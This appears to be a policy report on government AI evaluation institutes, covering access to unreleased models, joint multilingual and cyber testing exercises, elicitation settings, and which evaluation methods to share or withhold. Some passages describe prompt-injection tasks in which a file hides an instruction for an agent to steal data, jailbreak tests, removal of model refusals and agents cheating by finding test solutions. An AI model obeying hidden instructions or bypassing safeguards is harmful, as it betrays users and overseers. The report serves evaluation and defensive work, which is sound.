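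This agreement on method is real but narrow. Besides agents, the Network's document leaves out safeguard testing, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and tests that need expert judgement. It contains no advice on building new tests or interpreting results. Two institutes could therefore follow it closely, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

The omitted tests are largely the ones that matter most to national security, which often use agents and private tasks. The Network explains that new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. It may also have been easier for ten members to agree on tests that involve little sensitive material. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance. A common method for testing agents would be more useful and probably harder to write.

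The document advises evaluators outside government. It also doesn't cover members' obligations to one another or set rules for sharing private tasks, unpublished results or access between institutes.

### The US centre stops publishing its assessments

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Trump administration stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. Transformer gives no source for this claim. Later reporting supports the halt more firmly than the claim about who ordered it. The Associated Press also reported the halt and added that Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on models had suddenly stopped.

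Two unnamed sources told Transformer that the centre's tests and research continued. Some of its findings were also still made public, since AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, after the reported halt. Either the restriction didn't cover joint work or the centre could still contribute to a report that another government published.

NIST also continued to issue guidance. It helped publish the October practices for preventing incidents with agents and released its draft on uplift studies in November. Other governments could therefore still read how American officials recommend testing a model, but they could no longer count on seeing the US centre's findings.

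Developers' reports did not fill that gap. They sometimes include findings from government testers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither lists any that the US centre found. The centre may have found some and kept them confidential, so their absence is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

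The terms of American access also became harder to check. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The removal doesn't show that the agreements ended. Earlier that month, a spokesperson said the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

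### The White House request

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report. Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quoted an unnamed senior administration official, who said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official also noted that the companies are American and described the review as existing policy for every new frontier model.

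A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not immediately reply. The British government said in a statement that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, but did not confirm or deny the request. The main evidence is therefore the matching accounts of two anonymous officials, one on each side.

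The stated reason has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in government networks, a short delay gives officials time to repair them before more people can use the model. But this is a better argument for delaying customers than an allied institute, which would be looking for the same dangers and could help find them. Each extra tester adds some risk of a leak or an accident, and AISI had just had a serious accident. However, the reason the official gave Politico was the security of American systems, not AISI's conduct.

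Testing one after the other also leaves less time for the institute that goes second. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before its planned release. If the American review takes 30 days, the longest early access requested in Executive Order 14409, AISI has 12 days left. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. If both institutes could start at the same time, AISI would have the full six weeks.

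AISI could do little about the White House's request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The 2024 memorandum was little help either, because it is between two governments and the request was addressed to the companies.

Even if the request was voluntary, the companies had good reason to comply, because their next releases might depend on the same officials. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg. Transformer describes this as a use of export controls. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration had also begun deciding which organisations could have early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House calls participation voluntary.

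Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only model that public statements confirm AISI lacked. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and AISI wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access. Those statements don't establish that the White House request was the reason. The reports describe a request to OpenAI but don't identify a model that the company withheld. AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, but it may have run those tests before the request.

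### What access returned

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, gave firmer evidence on the record that month. According to The Indian Express, he confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, so his statement doesn't show that AISI had received Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's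 technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's report of the request and the Telegraph's report of the reversal, so the figure probably measures the gap between the two news stories. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by the first date, and neither report establishes when AISI could next run a test. The interruption may have been longer or shorter than 17 days, and may have differed between the two companies.

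By December, AISI clearly had extensive access to OpenAI's models. Its results on Zero Energy, published on 1 December, covered GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. AISI could therefore remove an important obstacle to elicitation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI planned further tests with other companies' models. The article doesn't state whether AISI tested the two OpenAI models before their release, so it's unclear whether AISI had regained the early access at issue in September.

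AISI's access to unreleased models also matters to its partners, because some of them may come to rely on AISI for what they learn about those models. Norway, for example, has committed only to explore exchanging knowledge of advanced systems with AISI. If AISI can't test a model, it has no findings of its own to share, so an American decision about AISI's access could also affect Norway.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to prepare for further interruptions by relying less on early access. They suggest that it develop Inspect into an industry standard, help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and act as an honest broker in research, since it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. These steps would give AISI lasting influence over how others test models. But a government can't use Inspect to learn anything about a model it isn't allowed to run, so AISI would still need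 the developer's cooperation or another institute willing to share its results.

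## What joint tests between institutes have found

The Network's members held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and all but one of the models they tested had public weights. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published account of a later exercise.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); UK (cyber) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK (cyber) |
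| Other participants | Other members gave input | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; the US helped analyse the cyber results | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models under test | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four, under the labels A, B, E and F |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests; cyber tasks | Fraud and data leaks; 119 cyber tasks |
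| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10; Japanese and Korean translations for cyber | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Settings | Each institute's own | One run; for cyber, ten attempts of up to 100 messages at temperature 1 | One run; for cyber, ten attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens at temperature 0.7 |

### The pilot of November 2024

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Singapore still measured a score of 89.9 per cent, compared with 94.8 per cent for the UK and 96.4 per cent for the US (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

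The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts. They found that the two causes were how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. Once they had aligned these, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, which eliminated about 60 per cent of its original errors. An institute working alone might never have looked for the fault, because a score of 89.9 per cent looks plausible.

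The three teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The UK gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model's F1 score was 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The US gave no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time tuning them. The model then scored 82.7, so the UK prompt had left an elicitation gap of at least nine points. Because the US changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

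Only the US ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the US team wrote its reasoning examples in English for every language, so weaker elicitation may explain part of that difference.

The institutes also ran the model on both Inspect and Moonshot, to start a discussion about making the two toolkits work together. They published no separate scores for each toolkit, so the pilot can't show how much the choice matters. Answer parsing and token limits can cause problems in either toolkit. Singapore's and the US's final scores on GSM8K were only 0.2 points apart. If Singapore used Moonshot, its own country's toolkit, and the US used Inspect, this suggests that the toolkit makes little difference once the settings match.

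The pilot changed how the members worked. For the February 2025 cyber tests, they agreed on prompts at the start and ran everything in Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review and saved time that members might otherwise have spent reconciling their results, but it doesn't estimate how much.

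### Harmful requests in ten languages

The main part of the February exercise measured safeguards, not capability. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model graded the replies. Each institute then had people check the grades in the languages they knew.

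*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's, but doesn't identify which model was which. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The models were generally weakest at resisting jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave an acceptable reply only about half the time.

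The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese replies and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Its most common error was to accept replies that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. If most of its errors in Japanese were of this kind, they would be about as large as the differences between languages that the institutes were trying to measure.

Translation caused a different kind of error, because even a correctly translated test item can become invalid. One prompt tested whether the models would help someone violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian annotators, who were judging the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped with the request did nothing wrong there.

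Most results came from a single run, although the institutes had been satisfied with the consistency across three runs in English and two in Japanese. In most languages, only a few people checked the annotations.

In the cyber part, the UK tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts. Ten attempts at each item produced 800 samples on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The Network's summary gives these counts and shows how members organised the work, but it gives no success rates, so other institutes cannot learn from it how well the model did or how much the language mattered.

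### Fraud and data leaks by agents

In July 2025, members of the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science moved on to testing AI agents. The network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main aim was to improve test methods, not to rank models. Adan and colleagues note that the US did not take part.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise. In the first half, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent user asked the agent to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to steal data. The agents used simulated tools, so they could do no real harm.

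Model A, the larger, closed model, passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and Model B, the smaller, open one, passed about 23 per cent. These figures reflect both safety and ability, because an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, but could fail an innocent task because it couldn't work the tools. In the English tests, agents failed to carry out roughly 30 per cent of the innocent tasks.

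Weak ability could also make an agent look safe. On tasks with innocent users, both models passed more often in Farsi than in English, even when an attacker had hidden an instruction. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The same problem can affect any safety test on a poorly elicited model, because an agent that can't complete an attack may get credit for resisting it.

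Translators also had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. If they changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, even a capable agent's search could fail. Inconsistent translations added noise to the comparison between languages.

Two other models graded the agents' work, and they disagreed with people more often than the February grader had. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives average disagreement rates of about 23 and 28 per cent. The graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were too lenient in most languages but stricter than people in Mandarin.

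### Which settings mattered in the cyber tests

The second half of the July exercise comes closest to a study of elicitation. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They used the US centre's public version of Cybench, although the centre took no part in these tests. They then changed one setting at a time.

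| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Two alternative prompts | No significant effect |
| No Python tool, or no command-line tools | No significant effect, but much higher token use |
| Temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent |
| Five attempts to ten | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

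The result for tokens fits what UK AISI later found about older models. Model E reached its cap on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench runs, which would normally suggest that the cap was too low. But doubling the cap barely helped, because the model often repeated itself. Transcripts show that in 55 per cent of its runs, Model E at some point repeated almost the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F did this in fewer than 4 per cent of its runs and often gave up early. UK AISI warns that evaluators may still under-elicit more capable models if they set a low limit, and its 2026 work with much larger budgets supports this.

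When a tool was missing, the agents found another way to do the same job. Without the Python tool, for example, they ran Python from the command line. On Intercode, this multiplied Model E's token use by about 13 and Model F's by about 120. With a tighter token cap, losing the tool might have lowered their scores considerably.

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about how temperature affected the two models. Their statistical analysis finds that Model E got worse as temperature rose while Model F did not, but their closing recommendations and UK AISI's summary state the reverse. The detailed results support the statistical analysis, so someone probably swapped the labels. The models also differed in two other sampling settings, which limited how unusual Model F's word choices could be. Those settings, rather than the model itself, may explain why Model F was less sensitive to temperature.

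Faults in the test environment make the other null results less convincing. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one task, both models failed all ten attempts, and at least one of them could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Another task named the wrong file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Seah and colleagues believe the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways. But when a fault stops a model from solving a task, a better prompt or a larger budget may have no visible effect, and evaluators could wrongly conclude that elicitation doesn't matter.

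### The British and American tests before release

In late 2024 the US centre, then called US AISI, and its British counterpart tested two closed models before their developers released them: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They improved and interpreted their methods together but ran separate tests. For Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) divided the work as follows:

| Field | US centre | UK AISI |
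|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench, a public set of research questions | Did not publish its findings |
| Cyber | Cybench | Public tasks and its own private ones |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, a public benchmark | Its own set of agent tasks |
| Safeguards | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | Several kinds of attack, including some on agents |

Both institutes used a simple ReAct-style loop but varied the tools and prompts by field. They tried each test on a development set, found and corrected faults that held the model back, and then ran the full set.

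The biology results show how much tools can matter. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on every part of LAB-Bench that the US centre tested, except questions about tables. When given tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

The institutes optimised their agents for the two Sonnet models but not for the OpenAI models they used for comparison, because they wanted to know whether the new Sonnet might be much more dangerous than existing models. As a result, small differences between the companies' models could be artefacts of this optimisation.

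The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the full run, so staff returned to the development tasks and then repeated the full run. The two institutes acknowledged that a version of o1 with better tool use might have scored higher.

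The US centre and UK AISI got different answers about how o1 compared with earlier models in cyber skills. On Cybench, the US centre found that o1 solved 45 per cent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model. UK AISI used 47 other exercises, 32 of them private. o1 solved 79 per cent of the exercises that UK AISI rated as suitable for a technical non-expert, while the best earlier model solved 90 per cent. Both models solved 46 per cent at the next difficulty level.

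o1 was ahead in the American tests but level or slightly behind in the British ones. Its American lead was four tasks out of 40, so chance may explain much of the disagreement. The tasks also differed, and one scaffold may have suited o1 better than the other. Neither institute ran the other's setup on its own tasks, which would have helped to separate these causes. Their error bars do not cover changes in agent design, as noted in the o1 report.

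In both reports, the institutes warn that they had limited access and that users would probably find ways to get more out of the models. The institutes also spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it.

The two bodies worked together again in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3.

### What these tests leave open

The exercises give good evidence that scores depend on settings, translation and grading, but much weaker evidence about the most a model can do. The pilot used two benchmarks that members already considered too easy for current models. The later exercises relied mainly on simple agents and public tasks, and the institutes did not retrain the models to strengthen their abilities. The tests of Sonnet and o1 involved more tuning, but took place within a short period before release.

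The exercises also gave some members little practice in elicitation. Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's role and found that the leaders always ran the models. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools for the July exercise, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the scoring method. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. The records don't show whether the two countries chose these roles. Either way, an institute that only annotates transcripts learns less about why a scaffold fails than one that has to repair it.

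None of the exercises measured whether sharing methods improves elicitation. The pilot came closest, since Singapore's score rose after the teams shared their code. But Singapore reran the same questions, and no comparable team kept working alone, so the pilot can't show whether Singapore would have found the fault by itself with another week of work.

### A test of sharing itself

In a better comparison, two institutes would test the same model separately, exchange methods, and then test it again on tasks new to both. They should use identical copies of an open-weight model so that neither the developer nor the hosting provider can affect the result.

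In the first round, each institute develops a setup alone, with the same staff hours and token budget, and measures a score. It then saves that setup and randomly splits its staff into two teams. One team receives the partner's scaffold, prompts and notes on failed attempts, while the other keeps working without them. Both teams get the same extra time and tokens and must not discuss the work with each other.

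In the second round, each institute runs three setups on the new tasks: the saved one, the one from the team that worked alone and the one from the team that received the partner's methods. Suppose they solve 40, 46 and 54 per cent of the tasks. The best estimate of the benefit of sharing is then eight points, the difference between the two teams' results. A before-and-after comparison would give 14 points, because it would include the six points that the team working alone gained from the extra time.

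Most of these exercises had too few tasks to detect an effect of that size. If switching to the partner's methods solves an extra 12 per cent of the tasks but fails 4 per cent that were solved before, an institute needs about 200 new tasks for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the net gain of eight percentage points would be only about three tasks, too few to distinguish from luck with one attempt at each.

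The institutes could keep their tasks private throughout. If two institutes each ran 200 tasks under each of three setups, they would make 1,200 runs. At $10 a run, the average in AISI's cyber study, the runs would cost about $12,000, probably much less than the staff time.

The institutes should also record the hours each team needed to reach a given score, since sharing methods might save work without raising the final score. They should include a password-locked model as well, to reveal any fault that one institute picks up from the other's scaffold.

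Testing one pair of institutes would not be enough to answer the question, because two that already use similar Inspect agents may have little to teach each other, while a new institute might learn a lot from an experienced one. The Network could repeat the comparison with several pairs, and members that have so far only done translation or annotation could run the models themselves.

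## Deciding which methods to share and which to withhold

In the proposed comparison between two institutes, each would keep its tasks private but share its scaffold, prompts and notes with the other. That is a reasonable starting point, but it won't suit every test. A prompt written by an experienced hacker may be more useful to a criminal than a task file, and a task that nobody will use again may be harmless to publish. An institute therefore has to weigh the gains and risks of sharing each part of its method.

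### What institutes gain by sharing

The best evidence for sharing methods comes from the November 2024 pilot. Singapore's institute compared code and logs with the British and American teams and found out why its mathematics score was low. After the teams aligned their settings, its score nearly matched the American one. The pilot therefore supports two of the claimed benefits of sharing: partners can catch one another's errors, and common settings make results easier to compare.

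From cases like this, we can infer that sharing methods also stops institutes from missing dangerous abilities. A program that loses correct answers can cause evaluators to miss a cyber skill as easily as a mathematical one, but the pilot didn't test cyber skills. Security work provides some evidence. NIST reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after joint evaluations by the US centre and UK AISI, but it doesn't separate what the cooperation added from what either institute would have found alone.

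Whether sharing saves effort is harder to establish. Thurnherr (*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, 2025) argues that institutes could avoid repeating one another's work if they saw preliminary results, research agendas and software early. The Network's members reported saving time in their February 2025 tests but gave no figure. Sharing also takes time, as Thurnherr acknowledges. If one institute spends two weeks documenting a scaffold that saves its only user one week, the two lose a week overall.

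She also expects sharing to strengthen institutes with less capacity, and gives Inspect as an example of software worth sharing. Free software lowers the cost of a first test, but a new team won't learn from it how to find and fix faults. An institute that wants to help a newer one should probably lend it an engineer for a few weeks as well as send it code.

Thurnherr's other arguments are political. If institutes agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness could also build trust in the British and American institutes, which are closer to the leading developers than other institutes are. She offers no measurements to support these arguments, and the one about companies moving is weak where an institute has no legal power over them.

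### What they risk

Leaked test items are the risk with the most evidence. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, and another in which contamination raised scores more when more material had leaked and when the model was larger. The figure of half is uncertain because, according to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the first study's abstract mentions substantial misuse of test data in mathematical reasoning but gives no fraction. Neither study measured leaks from tasks that two governments had exchanged in confidence, which should be less exposed than a public benchmark.

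Evaluators can put a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text, into a published test so that they or a developer can search for copies. The Canadian institute warns in its guidance that this offers limited protection. ISED points out that a developer can use a published test to generate new practice questions, which would help the model without containing the original text.

Developers can also tune to a test without ever seeing its questions. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and then published the best result. MINT Research identifies the developer as Meta, which ran the tests before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 5 points, and the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.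 A host can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or publishing the results of all of them.

The effect of training a model to work with an institute's published scaffold is less clear. The model may really become more capable in that scaffold, in which case the higher score is correct. But the score could still mislead someone who compares the model with one that had no such training, or who expects the same performance with different tools.

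The case for keeping elicitation techniques secret rests on reasoning about what the techniques do, rather than on recorded cases of misuse. Thurnherr warns that a leaked technique could help criminals draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and the Frontier Model Forum shares the concern in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The danger depends on how much a technique adds to what attackers already have. A loop that returns the output of each command to the model adds almost nothing, because anyone can download one. Even when the method stays secret, attackers can learn from the results which kinds of attack are worth pursuing.

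Sharing more widely also increases the number of people who can leak company or state secrets. If, hypothetically, each partner had a 3 per cent chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others, sharing it with all nine other members of the Network would carry a risk of about 24 per cent that at least one of them leaked it. An institute might therefore trust every partner and still refuse to send a file to all of them.

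An institute could also lose its access after a leak. Thurnherr argues that companies may stop volunteering information to an institute that mishandles it, and that an institute without legal powers may not even know what to ask for. State secrets are harder to negotiate over. NIST says the US centre develops evaluation methods with bodies that include the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so some of these methods may contain material the centre can't share with a foreign partner.

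If every institute uses the same tools, they may all miss the same fault. Thurnherr calls this a research "monoculture" but leaves it out of her framework for deciding what to share. If a public task names the wrong file, as one did in the July 2025 cyber tests, every evaluator who uses it will have the same fault. But public tasks let more people find such errors. Institutes can keep a common scaffold for comparisons and have a second team build another independently, which would reveal more than running the same code twice. Thurnherr also warns that a strategy becomes harder to correct once partners have adopted it, which is a good reason to label early methods as provisional.

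### Three proposals for drawing the line

The Canadian institute's guidance on selective disclosure applies to all kinds of evaluators. ISED allows three exceptions to its general rule of openness: dangerous datasets, insights from attacks on a model's safeguards, and test sets that could enter training data. It distinguishes the public from trusted actors, such as governments and oversight bodies, and from developers, who may need the full details of a vulnerability to fix it.

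Thurnherr considers the narrower question of what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network. For information that would be useful to share, she asks whether it could include a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

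The Frontier Model Forum's proposal covers only biology and reflects preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies. It has separate tiers for the public, trusted networks, and those directly responsible for managing the risk. Information moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard. The companies have a commercial interest in keeping some of this material private, but a government worried about biological weapons could reach the same conclusions.

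| Material | ISED | Thurnherr | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test method | Publish | Share with the Network | Publish |
| Detailed elicitation technique | Publish unless it would help attackers | Decide case by case | Trusted networks |
| Private, dangerous test items | Vetted recipients with a legitimate need | Decide case by case | Developers, evaluators and security bodies; sometimes trusted networks |
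| A way around a model's safeguards | The developer and trusted governments | Keep from the Network; perhaps tell an ally | Those who need it for a decision, until the risk is lower or a set time has passed |
| Results on an unreleased model | No separate rule | Keep from the Network until release, then decide case by case | No separate rule |

Thurnherr has no category for ways around safeguards, so that entry applies her general rule. All three would let an institute explain its general approach to other governments, but not publish a working attack on a model while the attack could still do harm. They differ more when the danger is uncertain. The Canadian default favours publication, the Forum's favours restriction, and Thurnherr leaves the decision to each government's priorities.

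If AISI found a way around a released model's safeguards, under the Canadian guidance it could send the details securely to other members of the Network. The Frontier Model Forum would limit the details to parties such as the developer and relevant national security bodies, at least until the developer had fixed the flaw or a period such as 12 months had passed. A time limit works badly for an open-weight model, because people may still be using copies that the developer cannot repair.

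The experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation techniques. Many were in favor, but not enough agreed for the techniques to go in the public tier. The Forum suggests that evaluators could publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general principles such as the use of tools, and share the details only with trusted networks. Outsiders would then know roughly how much effort the evaluators made, but not whether their techniques were sensible.

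The result of a test can also change what evaluators disclose. Some of the Forum's experts want evaluators to disclose more when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outside review is most useful for such claims because failing to elicit an ability is weaker evidence than eliciting it. The experts also consider disclosure safer here because the evaluator has already looked for the ability and not found it. That reasoning fails if the elicitation was weak, because an attacker could improve the published setup. The risk still seems worth taking for a closed model whose developer can restrict access if someone proves the claim wrong, but it is harder to justify for an open-weight model.

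When a model crosses a danger threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would let researchers publish little more than the overall level of risk. The public could then examine reassuring results closely but would have to take alarming ones largely on trust. An institute can reduce that problem by letting another government's specialists read the full report and publish whether they agree.

The Forum's brief gives conflicting advice on whether to name a vulnerable model. It favours naming any model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk, but elsewhere it advises against naming a model if its vulnerability could significantly increase biological risk. A model can meet both conditions, so an institute that adopts the tiers will need its own rule. The institute could tell the developer first and name the model once a fix is available.

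### Dividing up one cyber test

The hypothetical institute with 100 private cyber tasks now wants a partner in another country to be able to check its work. Its package has seven parts:

| Part | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General scaffold | Publish | Attackers can already get similar software, and outsiders may find faults |
| Prompts | Publish general instructions; share expert attack advice in confidence | The advice could supply skill that a novice lacks |
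| Budget settings | Publish | Readers need them to interpret failures, and they give attackers little help |
| Task files | Share the tuning tasks in confidence; withhold the evaluation tasks | A leak would not spoil the final test |
| Solutions | Share those for the tuning tasks in confidence; withhold the rest | Partners need some solutions to check for cheating |
| Transcripts | Share those from the tuning tasks in confidence; withhold the rest | They may contain tasks, solutions and a developer's secrets |
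| Method of removing refusals | Withhold | It would help a criminal as much as an evaluator, and partners can usually manage without it |

The Frontier Model Forum's tiers would restrict the details of the scaffold to trusted networks. But the Forum wrote the tiers for biology, where checking whether a technique works may take a laboratory, while a hacker can test a scaffold in an afternoon. The useful changes in this institute's scaffold were also ordinary, such as adding a file for notes. If the scaffold had contained a new way of planning attacks that greatly outperformed public software, the institute should have shared it only in confidence.

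The evaluator can judge the prompts in a similar way, by having staff run the tuning tasks with and without the expert advice. If the advice makes no difference, the partner doesn't need it. If it raises the score substantially, the partner needs it to reproduce the result, but criminals would benefit from it too.

The partner can use the 71 tuning tasks to check that its copy of the setup works. It should not run them on a closed model without an agreement on what the developer may store, because the developer's servers will receive every question. The institute should remove any task that depends on an unrepaired flaw in real software and report the flaw to the software's maintainers. It can publicly describe how it built and checked the tasks and add one or two invented examples, as ISED recommends for dangerous datasets.

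Solutions need tighter control than tasks because an agent that finds one on the test machine can immediately pass without the skill being tested. The partner should keep solutions on a separate machine and give them only to staff who review transcripts for cheating.

None of the three proposals has a category for transcripts, although transcripts are among the most useful things a partner can check. A simple rule is to protect a transcript as strictly as the most sensitive thing in it. The transcript of a successful run contains a solution, and even a failed run's transcript may contain most of an attack. Either may also include details of the institute's computers or the model's private reasoning, which the developer may consider a trade secret. The institute therefore needs the developer's consent before sharing some transcripts. A partner who doubts the final score could send a specialist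 to read the 25 evaluation transcripts on the institute's premises.

For a closed model, the partner can ask the developer for a version without safeguards, like those the US centre often receives, so governments may not need to exchange methods for removing refusals. For an open-weight model, the institute could keep the altered copy on its own machines and run the partner's tests there. The altered weights need the same protection as the method, because anyone who obtains the weights no longer needs the method. The public report can still state that staff removed refusals, and how often the model refused before and after.

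The Canadian guidance would permit the institute to send the method to a trusted government. Sending it might be right if the partner could get neither an altered model nor access to the institute's machines. The institute should also consider that a public scaffold, expert attack advice and an open model that no longer refuses could together make a working attack tool, even if each part seems fairly harmless on its own.

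### Cooperating without handing over the material

The simplest alternative is for the institute that owns the tasks to run them. A partner sends its scaffold, and the owner returns the score and perhaps a summary of the failures. The British and American institutes could have investigated their differing results for o1 this way without sharing any private questions.

The partner has to trust the owner to run the test competently and report every result. The partner can check for large errors by submitting the same open-weight model twice under different labels. If the first copy solves 15 of 25 tasks and the second solves 4, something has probably gone wrong. With so few tasks, a difference of two or three could be due to chance.

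An evaluator that runs a test on its own computers doesn't protect its questions if the model is closed. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe the usual dilemma, in which either the evaluator shows the developer its questions or the developer hands over the model's weights. Contracts and promises not to keep logs have long protected the questions, but Trask and colleagues argue that these can still fail to prevent an accidental leak into training data.

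#### Giving everything to a neutral host

A third party can hold both the test and the model. In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to do this. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the test and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The data provider learns how leading models perform on its problem, and no model provider receives the data. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, which is separate from the US centre's work on dangerous capabilities.

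AITE is still small and tests nothing dangerous. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which use text and images as input and require a text answer. They cover controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures (641 trials); checking variants in human genomes (10,000 trials); and recognising public safety events in images (3,000 trials). The programme began with results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but has set no dates. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on the current tasks may not carry over to new ones.

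Both sides have to trust NIST to protect their material and to run a good test. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, an American category for sensitive material that is not secret. But the programme's road map lists adequate security for such data as a goal for the finished system, so a provider should ask what protection exists now. Classified cyber tasks would need a different host, and a foreign government might hesitate to give even unclassified ones to an American agency.

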